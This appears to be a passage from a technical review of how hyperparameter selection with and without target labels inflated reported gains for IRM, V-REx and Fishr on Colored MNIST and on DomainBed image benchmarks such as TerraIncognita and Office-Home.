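A researcher should compute the gap within each repetition of a study, then take the mean and standard error of those gaps. Adding the two accuracies' standard errors is wrong, and the usual formula for independent quantities can also be wrong. On the banana data, kernel ridge regression had an error rate of 10.610% ± 0.051 with fresh selection and 10.384% ± 0.042 with the shortcut. Treating these as independent would give the difference a standard error of 0.066. Cawley and Talbot report 0.034, because both procedures used the same data splits and their error rates rose and fell together. With only three repetitions, a 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean, compared with about 2 for a large sample.

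Overlapping error bars can mislead for the same reason. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization* (2026) compares methods that combine video and audio. Its three leading specialized methods, MOOSA, SimMMDG and MBCD, score 70.95%, 70.81% and 70.17%, which differ by less than one standard deviation across seeds. The paper treats their order as unreliable. That is reasonable for the first two, but MBCD ranked below both of them with all three seeds. Three seeds are too few to confirm that MBCD is worse, but comparing the methods within each seed gives evidence that the separate error bars hide. Zaveri points out that repeated training runs are not additional target domains, so more seeds would not show whether the result holds on other targets.

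It is safer to report the honest gain and both methods' gaps in percentage points, each with its standard error, than to report selection's share of the total gain, G(M)/[A_o(M) − A_h(B)]. If the honest gain is 2 points and the gap is 4, selection accounts for two thirds of the 6-point total. But in the sketch example, the honest gain is −2 points and the gap is 8, so the share is 133%, which makes no sense as a part of a whole. The share is also unstable when both quantities are small. With an honest gain of 0.1 points and a gap of 0.3, it is 75%. If the honest gain fell to −0.2, a change well within the usual error, the share would be 300%.

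## How the colored-digit results were tuned and reported

Between 2019 and 2022, three papers introduced the training methods IRM, V-REx and Fishr and tested them on Colored MNIST. All three used the settings from a single hyperparameter search. The 2019 paper doesn't describe that search, and one of the later papers states that the tuning assumed access to the test distribution. Settings matter a great deal on this dataset, because a model that does better on the source domains can do far worse on the target.

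### Building the dataset

Arjovsky and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard set of grayscale images of handwritten digits. They processed each image in four steps:

1. Assign a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label as a color code, then flip the code with probability p. The value of p is 0.2 in the first source domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the target domain.
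4. Color the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Color therefore agrees with the label on 80% of images in one source domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the target. For example, an image of a 7 has a 75% chance of keeping the label 1. If it does, it is red 90% of the time in the second source domain but 10% of the time in the target.

Two reference scores follow from these numbers. A model that uses only color is right on 80% and 90% of images in the two source domains, an average of 85%, and on 10% in the target. A model that uses only shape and recognizes every digit is right whenever step 2 left the label unchanged, which is 75% of the time in every domain.

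Combining shape with color does not improve accuracy on the source domains. Color predicts the label better than shape there because it depends on the final label, including its noise. When the two clues conflict in the pooled source data, color gives the correct label about 65% of the time (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75). The most accurate rule is to follow color on every image, so no model can be expected to exceed 85% on new source images.

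### The IRM penalty

ERM has every reason to learn the color rule. IRM instead looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every source domain. Enforcing this exactly means solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty. Training minimizes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

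Here Φ is the model, Rᵉ is its average loss in source domain e, and λ is the penalty weight. The number w multiplies the model's output and is fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss in domain e would change if w moved away from 1. If it is zero in every domain, the model's outputs are already scaled correctly for all of them. Setting λ to zero gives ERM.

On the colored digits, the model outputs log-odds. The sign gives the predicted class, and the size gives the confidence. For a model that uses only color, the best size is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first source domain and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so any single size is wrong for at least one domain and produces a penalty. For a model that uses only shape, the best size is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both domains, so the penalty can be zero.

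The color model has the lower loss. With the compromise value ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, its loss is 0.51 in one domain and 0.34 in the other, while the shape model's is 0.56 in both. The color model's squared gradients add up to only 0.015, but in this simplified comparison a λ of about 20 is enough to give the shape model the lower penalized loss.

A third kind of model, which outputs zero for every image, also avoids the penalty because changing w has no effect. Such a model predicts nothing, and only the loss term in the formula counts against it.

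### The 2019 results

The next table sets the calculated reference scores beside the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Source domains (%) | Target domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Color only, calculated | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only, calculated | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

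ERM's source accuracy is above the 85% that color alone allows, so the network must have memorized some of its training images. Its low target accuracy shows that it relied mostly on color. IRM scored 16.6 points lower than ERM on the source domains and 49.8 points higher on the target, where it was still 6.1 points below the grayscale model.

This paper alone is not enough to split those 49.8 points into an honest gain and a selection gap, because it contains no IRM score known to come from honest selection.

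### What is known about the search

Arjovsky and colleagues state that they chose λ for a synthetic regression task in the same paper by cross-validation on one of the three training domains. They do not explain, in the main text or the appendices, how they chose it for Colored MNIST. The front page of Facebook Research's *Code repository for Invariant Risk Minimization* has a citation and license information but does not describe the search.

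The details come from later papers. In an appendix to *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) list the settings and attribute them to a random search over 50 trials for IRM.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Hidden dimension of the network | 390 |
| Learning rate | 0.00049 |
| Weight of the L2 regularizer | 0.0011 |
| Penalty weight λ after the jump | 91,257.19 |
| Step at which the penalty jumps | 190 |
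| Total training steps | 501 |

In their main text, Ramé and colleagues call the hyperparameter search a grid search, but a grid would normally contain round numbers, and the full value of λ has eleven decimal places. They do not say which data the 50 trials were scored on.

In an early version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) state more explicitly that, "following Arjovsky et al. (2019)", they assume access to the test distribution for hyperparameter tuning. This is direct evidence of how they regarded their own results, but a second-hand account of the original IRM hyperparameter search, since none of them co-wrote the IRM paper.

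The published accuracies also suggest that the search did not rank settings by source accuracy. IRM's reported setting scored 70.8% on the source domains, where a model that relied on color would have scored about 85%. If even one of the 50 trials had produced such a model, source-domain validation would have ranked it above the reported setting. Leave-one-domain-out validation would have done no better. With two source domains, holding one out leaves a single domain for training, so the penalty has no second domain to compare, and a model that relies on color still scores 80% or 90% on the domain held out.

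This does not prove that target labels guided the choice, because the source data contain another usable signal. A fixed model has one accuracy on images whose color agrees with the label and another on images whose color does not. Its overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two, and so changes along a straight line as the share of agreeing images changes. Krueger and colleagues found that extending this line from the source domains predicts accuracy on differently colored test sets well. If A₈₀ and A₉₀ are a model's accuracies in the two source domains, the prediction for the target is

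8 × A₈₀ − 7 × A₉₀.

The formula correctly gives 10% for the color model and 75% for the shape model. It multiplies sampling noise by about 10.6. With 5,000 validation images per domain, the estimate for a model that is right 70% of the time would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is still small enough to tell the color model from the shape model. The rule needs no target labels, but whoever uses it must know that the color correlation is what will change, and by how much. None of the three papers describes choosing settings this way.

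Target accuracy therefore probably played some part in the 2019 search. It is unknown whether the trials were ranked by target accuracy alone or by a mix of source and target accuracy, and whether the ten reported runs include the one that won the search. If they do, the average partly reflects that run's luck.

### One search behind three methods

V-REx, the main method of Krueger and colleagues, penalizes the variance of the average loss across source domains. It would penalize the color model, whose losses are 0.51 and 0.34, but not the shape model, whose losses are equal. Fishr penalizes differences between domains in how much gradients vary from example to example, where a training example's gradient gives the direction and size of the change it would make to the network's weights.

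Both papers kept the IRM settings and replaced only the penalty. V-REx reached 68.7% on the target, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Ramé and colleagues then ran all the methods themselves, ten times each. The last column below shows their results after they removed the color from the target images.

| Method | Source (%) | Target (%) | Target in grayscale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 14.0 ± 0.7 | 71.0 ± 0.7 |
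| IRM | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 0.2 |
| V-REx | 71.7 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.5 | 68.6 ± 2.2 |
| Fishr, all layers | 69.6 ± 0.9 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 70.2 ± 0.7 |
| Fishr, final layer only | 71.0 ± 0.9 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 70.2 ± 1.1 |
| Fishr, earlier layers only | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 73.8 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 0.9 |

Fishr's lead of 4.0 points over V-REx has a standard error of about 0.6, so seed-to-seed variation is unlikely to explain it. But ten runs with the same settings cannot show how the methods would compare under different settings.

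The shared settings probably did not favor the newer methods, V-REx and Fishr. The search had tuned the penalty's weight and the timing of its jump for IRM, which should, if anything, have held the other two back. The comparison with ERM is less even, because ERM has no penalty and could not benefit from this search.

ERM's 71.0% on grayscale images is the highest in its column. Its network had learned to recognize the digits about as well as any of the others, but still relied on color when color was available. On this task, the penalties mainly change which of its features a network uses.

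In the last row, Fishr was applied only to the layers before the final one and scored 73.8% on the target, 8.2 points more than on the source domains. By the straight-line relation above, this model was right on about 64% of images whose color agreed with the label and about 75% of those whose color did not, so it had partly learned to use color backwards. Krueger and colleagues warn that target accuracy above source accuracy usually means a model has learned a degenerate rule such as "not color".

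A model that followed that rule on every image would score 15% on the source domains and 90% on the target. The 75% often listed as the optimum is therefore a limit only for models that ignore color, and selecting by target accuracy alone can favor a model that depends on color in a new way. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues counted a setting in their own searches as successful only if its target accuracy was above chance and below its source accuracy.

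Ramé and colleagues also repeated the comparison without the label noise of step 2, so that shape predicted the label perfectly, again using the inherited settings. ERM scored 91.8% on the target, IRM 82.2%, and V-REx 95.3%. IRM, which had been far ahead of ERM with the noise, was now 9.6 points behind. They connect this to earlier work in which IRM fails when the invariant feature is fully predictive. The settings may also have contributed, since they were chosen for the noisy version.

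### Struck-through results

Krueger and colleagues strike through results they obtained by tuning on the test set, and they explain the mark in the caption of their Colored MNIST table. In the early version of the paper, they also call the task "methodologically unsuited for benchmarking" and present the experiment only as a demonstration that REx and IRM, unlike ERM, can generalize despite spurious features when properly tuned.

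Target-tuned results can support the claim that the penalty can steer a network away from color, because one good setting is enough to show it.

In the same paper, Krueger and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and penalty weight for VLCS, a photograph dataset, by average accuracy on its target domains, and also struck through the resulting scores. They then used the same values for PACS. They reasoned that every PACS domain serves as a target in turn, so looking at any PACS results before choosing the values would have spoiled the evaluation.

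V-REx led ERM by 1.7 points on VLCS, where the tuning took place, and by 0.5 points on PACS. The difference between these leads does not measure a selection gap, because the datasets differ, but only the PACS lead is free of the authors' own tuning on the target. The PACS lead still needs a qualification, because the remaining settings came from the public code of an earlier method.

Ramé and colleagues disclose less about the colored digits. They state in the heading of their results table that all methods use hyperparameters optimized for IRM, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. A reader would not learn from this that target data may have helped to choose those hyperparameters.

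### When the penalty rises

The jump in λ at step 190 is one of the settings that most affect these results. Each training step used the whole training set, so a step is one epoch. For the first 190 epochs, the network trains almost as it would under ERM. Then λ jumps to 91,257 and stays there. In *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent programmer asked users for settings that would make training stable, and later worked out from the original code that the penalty jumps instead of rising gradually.

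Krueger and colleagues raised the penalty at different epochs and recorded the resulting target accuracy. They call choosing the correct epoch essential for good performance, and in their runs it was around 100. An exponential decay schedule did significantly worse than a sudden jump, though it still exceeded 50% accuracy.

If the penalty weight rises too early, the network will not yet have learned useful features. At a weight of 91,257, the color model described earlier would have a penalty of about 1,370, compared with losses below 1. Training then depends almost entirely on the penalty, and the easiest way to reduce it is to give the same output for every image. Krueger and colleagues observed that the penalty pushes the network toward such a constant predictor and prevents further learning.

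If the penalty rises too late, the network has already begun to memorize its training images. It can then predict their labels correctly and confidently whatever their color, so the losses in both source domains approach zero. The penalties, which measure the losses' differences and gradients, therefore shrink too. When Krueger and colleagues trained a network long enough with plain ERM, both the IRM and V-REx penalties fell to low values, although neither was part of the training objective. The penalties could no longer detect that the network still relied on color for new images.

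*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) reaches the same conclusion theoretically, showing that IRM degenerates to ERM when a model overfits. In the paper's experiments, IRM methods that worked well in typical settings did significantly worse when the network was slightly larger or had less training data. A jump that suits one network may therefore come too late for another.

Other settings matter as well. Krueger and colleagues made harder versions of Colored MNIST in which the source domains also differ in their mix of digits or their shades of red and green. For each level of difficulty, they drew 340 random combinations of settings, placing the jump between steps 50 and 250 and setting the penalty weight between 100 and 1,000,000. In three of the harder cases, V-REx beat chance on the target in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, and IRM never did. Success may be more common on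 the original task, but when so few settings work, a researcher needs some way to recognize them, and choosing by source accuracy favors models that rely on color.

Krueger and colleagues propose a guideline for when to raise the penalty that uses only source data. The researcher holds out some source images and tracks the gap between training and validation accuracy. The two accuracies stay close while the network is learning features that apply to new images. When the gap starts to grow, the network has begun to memorize, and the researcher raises the penalty. In their Colored MNIST runs, raising it then gave the best target accuracy.

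They acknowledge that the idea came from patterns they observed in Colored MNIST training runs and that it needs testing on a different task, which they left to future work. Success on the colored digits is not an independent test, because they had used target accuracy on those same digits to see which moment was best. The guideline also leaves open the penalty weight, learning rate and network size, so a researcher would need a source-only rule for those too to make the whole selection without target data.

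## What the colored-digit gains became under honest selection

In July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the IRM paper, reran the colored-digit experiment as part of DomainBed, with a fixed search procedure and three selection rules. IRM's advantage over ERM disappeared when they selected models by source validation, and much of it returned when they selected by target accuracy.

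### The scores under three rules

The original experiment had one target, the domain in which color agrees with the label on only 10% of images. DomainBed makes each of the three domains the target in turn, trains on the other two and averages the results. It also replaces the original fully connected network with a small convolutional one. The 2021 conference version of the study reports new runs and adds V-REx. The table gives average target accuracy in percent, with standard errors over three repetitions.

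| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 | IRM, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | IRM, 2021 | V-REx, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 36.3 ± 0.4 | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 40.3 ± 4.2 | 36.9 ± 0.3 |
| Oracle | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 70.2 ± 0.2 | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 67.0 ± 1.3 |

These averages combine targets with very different results. The next table shows the 2020 results for each target, which is named by how often color agrees with the label there.

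| Method and rule | 90% target | 80% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, source validation | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 |
| IRM, source validation | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| ERM, leave-one-domain-out | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 |
| IRM, leave-one-domain-out | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| ERM, oracle | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 |
| IRM, oracle | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

An average of 52% therefore combines two scores near 73% with one of 10%. Nearly all of the selection gap comes from the target with the 10% score, where color is reversed. The 2021 results follow the same pattern. On that target, oracle selection raised ERM from 10.0% to 28.7%, IRM from 10.2% to 58.5% and V-REx from 10.2% to 55.2%.

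Only the 10% target matches the original experiment, in which IRM led ERM by 49.8 points. Under source validation, IRM's lead on that target was 0.1 points in 2020 and 0.2 in 2021.

Averaging over targets can make a method look better at ignoring color than it is. In 2021, ARM, a method that adjusts its predictions to the batch of images it receives, had the highest average under source validation, at 56.2%. It scored 82.0% on the 90% target, more than the 75% that shape alone allows, so it must have used color. On the reversed target it scored 10.2%, about the same as the other methods.

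### Splitting the gain

The next table applies the earlier formulas to IRM and V-REx. All figures are percentage points, averaged over the three targets.

| Quantity | IRM, 2020 | IRM, 2021 | V-REx, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method with oracle minus ERM with source validation | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Honest gain over ERM | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Selection gap of the method | 18.4 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Selection gap of ERM | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
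| Method with oracle minus ERM with oracle | 11.7 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

Using the 2020 results, a paper could have compared oracle-selected IRM with honestly selected ERM and reported a gain of 18.2 points, all of it due to selection. Selecting ERM with the oracle too reduces the gain by 6.5 points, to 11.7. On the reversed target alone, the remaining gain is 35.2 points, which averaging over the three targets divides by three.

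The 11.7-point gain is good evidence that the penalty changes what a network learns. Each method had 20 candidates, and IRM's included a model that depended much less on color than ERM's best. The standard errors are far too small for chance to explain the difference. However, a user without target labels still loses 0.2 points with IRM.

Earlier target tuning may also have affected the comparison. DomainBed draws IRM's penalty weight λ from a range of 0.1 to 100,000, which includes the value of about 91,257 from the original search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz knew about that search, so its results may have influenced the range.

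Part of an oracle advantage on this dataset may reflect guessing. A model that ignores its input scores 50% on the reversed target, which is better than any model that mostly follows color. In 2020, MMD, a method that makes feature distributions similar across domains, beat ERM by 4.9 points when both used oracle selection, but it scored 50.2% on the reversed target, no better than guessing. IRM's 65.2% is clearly better than guessing. Its 58.5% in 2021 has a standard error of 3.3, and V-REx's 55.2% has a standard error of 4.0, so with only three repetitions neither is clearly better than guessing.

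Someone with target labels could do better than any of these methods. ERM is right on 10% of the reversed images, and there are only two classes, so flipping every prediction would give 90% accuracy. The oracle scores help diagnose what the penalty does, but they are not a sensible goal for a user who has the labels.

### Why source validation picks the color model

When the target is the reversed domain, the color model scores 85% on source images and the shape model scores 75%, so source validation selects the color model if both are candidates.

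More validation data would only make this choice more certain. DomainBed divides 70,000 digits among three domains and keeps 20% of each for validation, which gives about 9,300 images from the two source domains. The standard error of an accuracy near 80% is then about 0.4 points, while the models differ by at least 10 points.

IRM's pool almost always contains a color model. In the simplified comparison from the previous section, λ had to reach about 20 before the shape model had the lower penalized loss. DomainBed draws λ evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 38% of draws fall below that threshold. In a search with 20 draws, the chance that none falls below it is less than one in 10,000. The search can also delay the penalty by up to 10,000 steps, which adds candidates that train like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the methods they tested behave like ERM under some settings.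 Source validation selects those settings here, so a tie with ERM under honest selection does not mean that the penalty has no effect at other settings.

For the other two targets, the reversed domain is one of the sources. Color then agrees with the label on only 45% or 50% of the pooled source images, so it is almost useless for predicting the label, while shape still predicts it correctly 75% of the time. Source validation therefore picks a model that relies on shape, and all the methods score near 73%. Source validation works when the relationship between color and label differs enough across the source domains to show that color is unreliable.

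Leave-one-domain-out validation fails differently, because it can select a network that has learned nothing. If the target is the 90% domain, the researcher trains on the 80% domain and validates on the reversed one, then swaps them. A network that learns the color rule scores 10% in one test and 20% in the other, while one that has learned nothing scores 50% in both. This probably explains why ERM scored 50.0% and 50.1% on the two ordinary targets in 2021. When the reversed domain is the target, leave-one-domain-out validation also favors the color model, and ERM's target accuracy is again 10%.

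A larger pretrained network does not solve the problem. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* reports that linear classifiers trained on features from the largest CLIP model averaged 52.5% on Colored MNIST, and those trained on features from EVA, an image model with a billion parameters, averaged 51.3%. The same EVA model reached 98.7% on PACS. Better features help a network recognize unfamiliar drawing styles, but color remains the better predictor on the Colored MNIST source domains.

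### Is the penalty or the selection rule at fault?

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization* attributes these results to the color correlation in the validation data, and argues that many methods may therefore score lower in DomainBed than they could. On this view, IRM can find the right model, but researchers need a better way to select it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's first recommendation is that anyone who proposes a domain generalization method should also specify how to select its models. In the 2020 version, they argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, since any model parameter could be treated as a hyperparameter. IRM, for example, learns color with a small λ and can learn shape with a suitable large one, so describing the method without saying how to choose λ leaves open which of the two it will learn.

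The IRM penalty helps on colored digits across many settings, not just in the best run. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, trained IRM and ERM 100 times each, drawing settings at random from the ranges used in the original search. They compared the whole distributions of results, and IRM had much lower loss on the reversed target.

They made this comparison because they considered the original one unfair. By their account, Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily, but chose IRM's by picking the model with the highest minimum accuracy across the two source domains and the target. This account is second-hand, but it is more specific than anything in the three papers discussed in the previous section. Selecting models this way would explain why the search avoided both the color rule and its reverse, since each scores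 only 10% in at least one domain, while a perfect shape model scores 75% in all three.

Kamath and colleagues also tried choosing the model with the lowest value of IRM's training objective, instead of selecting by source accuracy. They fixed λ at a million to make the values comparable. The chosen model did notably worse on the target than one that always outputs zero, probably because the penalty shrinks once a network memorizes its training images, an effect Krueger and colleagues observed. Kamath and colleagues write that they know of no principled way to choose λ.

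The penalty can also favor the wrong model even with unlimited data, because it checks only whether multiplying a model's output by a constant would reduce the loss in some source domain. Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for color. Shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, while color agreed 80% of the time in one source domain and 75% in the other. A model that uses both bits can pass the check in every domain and have a lower source loss than a model that uses only shape.

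The next table gives the squared-error losses in their example. Each model minimizes its objective exactly.

| Model | Source, color 80% | Source, color 75% | Target, color 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version of IRM, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical form of IRM depends on color more than ERM does here, and increasing λ makes this worse. All the models except the one that outputs zero predict the same classes, so the harm shows up in their confidence, not their accuracy. Adding source domains does not help if color disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits colored this way, IRM was about as bad as ERM, but not worse.

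In this variant, choosing λ better would not make IRM work, because the penalty itself favors the wrong model. By the same analysis, a large λ leads to the shape model on the standard colored digits. It is therefore reasonable to blame the selection rule for IRM's failure on the standard benchmark, but not for its failures in general.

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues measure invariance by training a classifier to guess which domain an image came from, using only the network's internal representation of it. If the classifier does no better than chance, the representation is invariant. On Colored MNIST, they conclude that most methods fail because they achieve invariance across the source domains but not on the target.

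This finding weakens the hope that researchers could select a model by checking its invariance on source data, since the failing models pass that check. Galstyan and colleagues can detect the problem only because their measurements use target images. They also split a model's target error into four parts:

- its error on the source domains
- the additional error that remains on the target even after refitting the final classifier there with target labels
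- the additional error from requiring one classifier to work for sources and target together
- the additional error because training did not find that shared classifier

Because the last three parts require target labels, this tool can explain a failure after the fact but cannot be part of an honest selection rule. It can show whether a network lacks the right features or has them but uses them badly.

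### A selection rule built from source data

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization* proposes a rule that meets the demand for completeness without target data. It rebuilds the validation set so that color no longer predicts the label:

1. Train a network to guess which source domain an image came from, using the image's label and a learned representation of the image. Shape relates to the label in the same way in both domains, so the representation has to capture color.
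2. For each validation image, find another with a similar representation but a different label. For a red digit labeled 1, this should be a red digit labeled 0.
3. Put both images in a new validation set and choose the model with the highest accuracy on it.

If the matching is perfect, a color model scores 50% on the new set and a shape model still scores up to 75%, which reverses their order. The paper also applies the same matching to the training batches. The table shows average accuracy over the three targets, with accuracy on the reversed target in parentheses. The oracle column comes from DomainBed's 2021 results.

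| Method | Source validation | Balanced validation | Oracle | Balanced validation and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 (10.0) | 58.2 (30.7) | 57.8 (28.7) | 71.2 (69.7) |
| IRM | 52.0 (10.2) | 61.4 (40.1) | 67.7 (58.5) | 69.5 (67.6) |
| V-REx | 51.8 (10.2) | 65.1 (49.9) | 67.0 (55.2) | 70.6 (68.3) |

Balanced validation closes about 60% of the selection gap for IRM and almost 90% for V-REx. For ERM, it slightly outperforms oracle selection, which is possible because DomainBed's oracle selection uses only the last checkpoint of each run. IRM's honest gain over ERM rises from 0.5 to 3.2 points and V-REx's from 0.3 to 6.9, so the earlier selection rule had obscured a real difference between the methods.

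On the reversed target, V-REx reaches only 49.9% accuracy and IRM 40.1%, each with a standard error of about 5 points, so neither does better than guessing. A better selection rule stops these methods from returning a pure color model, but it does not produce a good classifier.

Balancing the training data makes a much larger difference. ERM then scores 69.7% on the reversed target without using any target labels, which is higher than the 66.9% Arjovsky and colleagues reported for IRM after a search that probably used target labels. With balanced data, IRM and V-REx do slightly worse than ERM, so their penalties add nothing once the training procedure can identify color well enough to balance it.

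The method assumes that whatever distinguishes the source domains, apart from the labels, is spurious, which is true of the colored digits by construction. If two hospitals differed in how clearly their scanners show a real sign of disease, the same balancing procedure could remove useful information. The method also needs the correlation to vary among the source domains, since the first network would have no difference to detect between two domains with identical coloring.

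A simpler rule measures accuracy separately on the validation images whose color agrees with the label and on those whose color does not, then averages the two. A model that uses only color gets 100% and 0%, an average of 50%, while a perfect shape model gets 75% on both. The rule uses only source labels, but the researcher must know in advance which feature will stop predicting the label.

### Validating on a domain between source and target

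*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* instead sets aside a separate domain for validation. It tested eight methods, including ERM, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. Colored MNIST partly motivated the study, which notes that most of the gains on that dataset vanish when researchers do not select on the test domain.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers added an artificial feature to the medical records by copying the label and flipping the copy with a set probability. In the version with the strongest correlation, the feature agreed with the label 100%, 90% and 80% of the time in the three training domains, 50% in the validation domain and 10% in the test domain.

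When the feature agrees with the label 50% of the time, it carries no information, so a model that relies on it gains nothing in validation. For the colored digits, the agreement would not have to be exactly 50%, because a perfect shape model would score higher than both the color rule and its reverse in any validation domain where color agrees with the label between 25% and 75% of the time.

This selection is honest in that it uses no labels from the target domain. But the researchers set both the validation probability of 0.5 and the test probability of 0.9, so they knew which correlation would change and in which direction. The study describes the validation domain as a source of limited information from an environment closer to where the model will be used. A real hospital would need labeled records from a place where the misleading correlation has already weakened, and some reason to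 think its patients differ from the training data in the same way. Records from a validation hospital chosen without that knowledge might contain the same correlation, and selecting models on them could then lead to the same bad choices as source validation.

Even with this help, the study found no consistent, significant improvement over ERM on the X-rays. On the intensive-care data, some methods did slightly better than ERM, but only when the spurious correlation was strong.

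Labeled data from an in-between domain can also be used for training, which makes ERM a stronger baseline. Suppose a researcher adds a third source domain to the colored digits, equal in size to the other two, in which color agrees with the label half the time. Color is then right on 73.3% of the pooled source images, slightly less than the 75% for shape. With enough data and nearly perfect digit recognition, plain ERM would follow shape whenever the two conflict, and the color model would no longer score higher in source validation.

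## The selection gap on photographs and sensor data

The large selection gaps on Colored MNIST may not be typical, because the dataset is designed so that the feature that works best on the source domains fails on the target. Gaps are usually much smaller on ordinary photographs and drawings. ERM's gap is below 1.5 points on four of DomainBed's five benchmarks of this kind but exceeds 5 points on the fifth, which consists of wildlife photographs.

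### ERM's gap on five image benchmarks

The table gives ERM's average target accuracy in percent, with standard errors, from the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed. The last column gives the selection gap in the new runs for the 2021 version.

| Dataset | Domains | Source validation | Oracle | Gap, 2020 | Gap, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Four photo collections, 5 classes | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
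| PACS | Four drawing and photo styles, 7 classes | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 0.3 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Office-Home | Everyday objects in four styles, 65 classes | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 67.1 ± 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals at four camera locations, 10 classes | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 52.7 ± 0.2 | +5.5 | +6.9 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, 345 classes | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 41.6 ± 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

A dataset's average can hide a large gap on one target. On PACS, most of the 1.4 points come from cartoons, where oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy from 77.9% to 82.8%. On photographs, ERM scored 97.8% under source validation, which left little room for improvement.

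The selection gap can be small even where accuracy is low. Quickdraw, one of DomainNet's domains, consists of hasty doodles, and ERM scored 12.8% on it under source validation and 13.4% under oracle selection. None of the 20 settings produced a good model for doodles, so a better selection rule could have helped only slightly. On TerraIncognita, the pool contained noticeably better models that source validation did not select.

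### Why camera traps produce a large gap

A camera trap is a fixed camera that automatically photographs passing animals. Each TerraIncognita domain contains the camera-trap pictures from one location. For ERM, the selection gap was 9.1 points at location L100, 6.2 at L38, 5.7 at L46 and 1.0 at L43.

The likely reason is that pictures from one camera share a background and a viewing angle. DomainBed splits each location's pictures at random, so the source validation images show the same places as the training images. A network that has learned which animals tend to appear against which backgrounds will do well on the validation images. A new location has different backgrounds and may also have a different mix of species.

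An experiment by Yu and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared training a whole pretrained network with training only its last layer, which leaves the features from pretraining unchanged. When L38 was the target, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy, so learning more from the other cameras had made the network less accurate there. The result covers only one location, and the experiment did not examine backgrounds directly.

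Leave-one-domain-out validation gave ERM 46.2% on TerraIncognita, one point less than ordinary source validation, even though it tests each model on a camera left out of its training. Each trial model is trained on only two cameras, and the held-out camera may not resemble the target.

Some of the gap may also come from lucky training runs, which DomainBed's oracle can select. Yu and colleagues left TerraIncognita out of their leaderboards because results on it fluctuated so much, both in their experiments and in DomainBed. Still, all nine methods in DomainBed's first version scored higher with the oracle on this dataset, by 3.0 to 6.3 points, so the gap is not specific to ERM.

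### Why Office-Home's gap is slightly negative

The negative gap on Office-Home comes mainly from one target. With artworks as the target, ERM scored 62.7% under source validation and 61.2% under the oracle, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.4. Across the nine methods, the dataset's gaps ranged from −0.8 to +0.8 and averaged −0.1, so selecting with target labels had no consistent effect.

Oracle selection uses a fifth of the target images, about 780 per Office-Home domain on average. With that many images, one model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Noise of that size can produce a small negative gap, and so can restricting the oracle to final checkpoints.

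DomainNet's small gap needs a different explanation. Its domains average about 98,000 images, so the oracle selects on roughly 19,600 images, and the standard error of each accuracy estimate is about 0.35 points. With so little noise, the oracle should find a clearly better model if the pool has one. ERM's final models probably either differ little in target accuracy or rank in much the same order on source and target data.

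### Fishr on seven datasets

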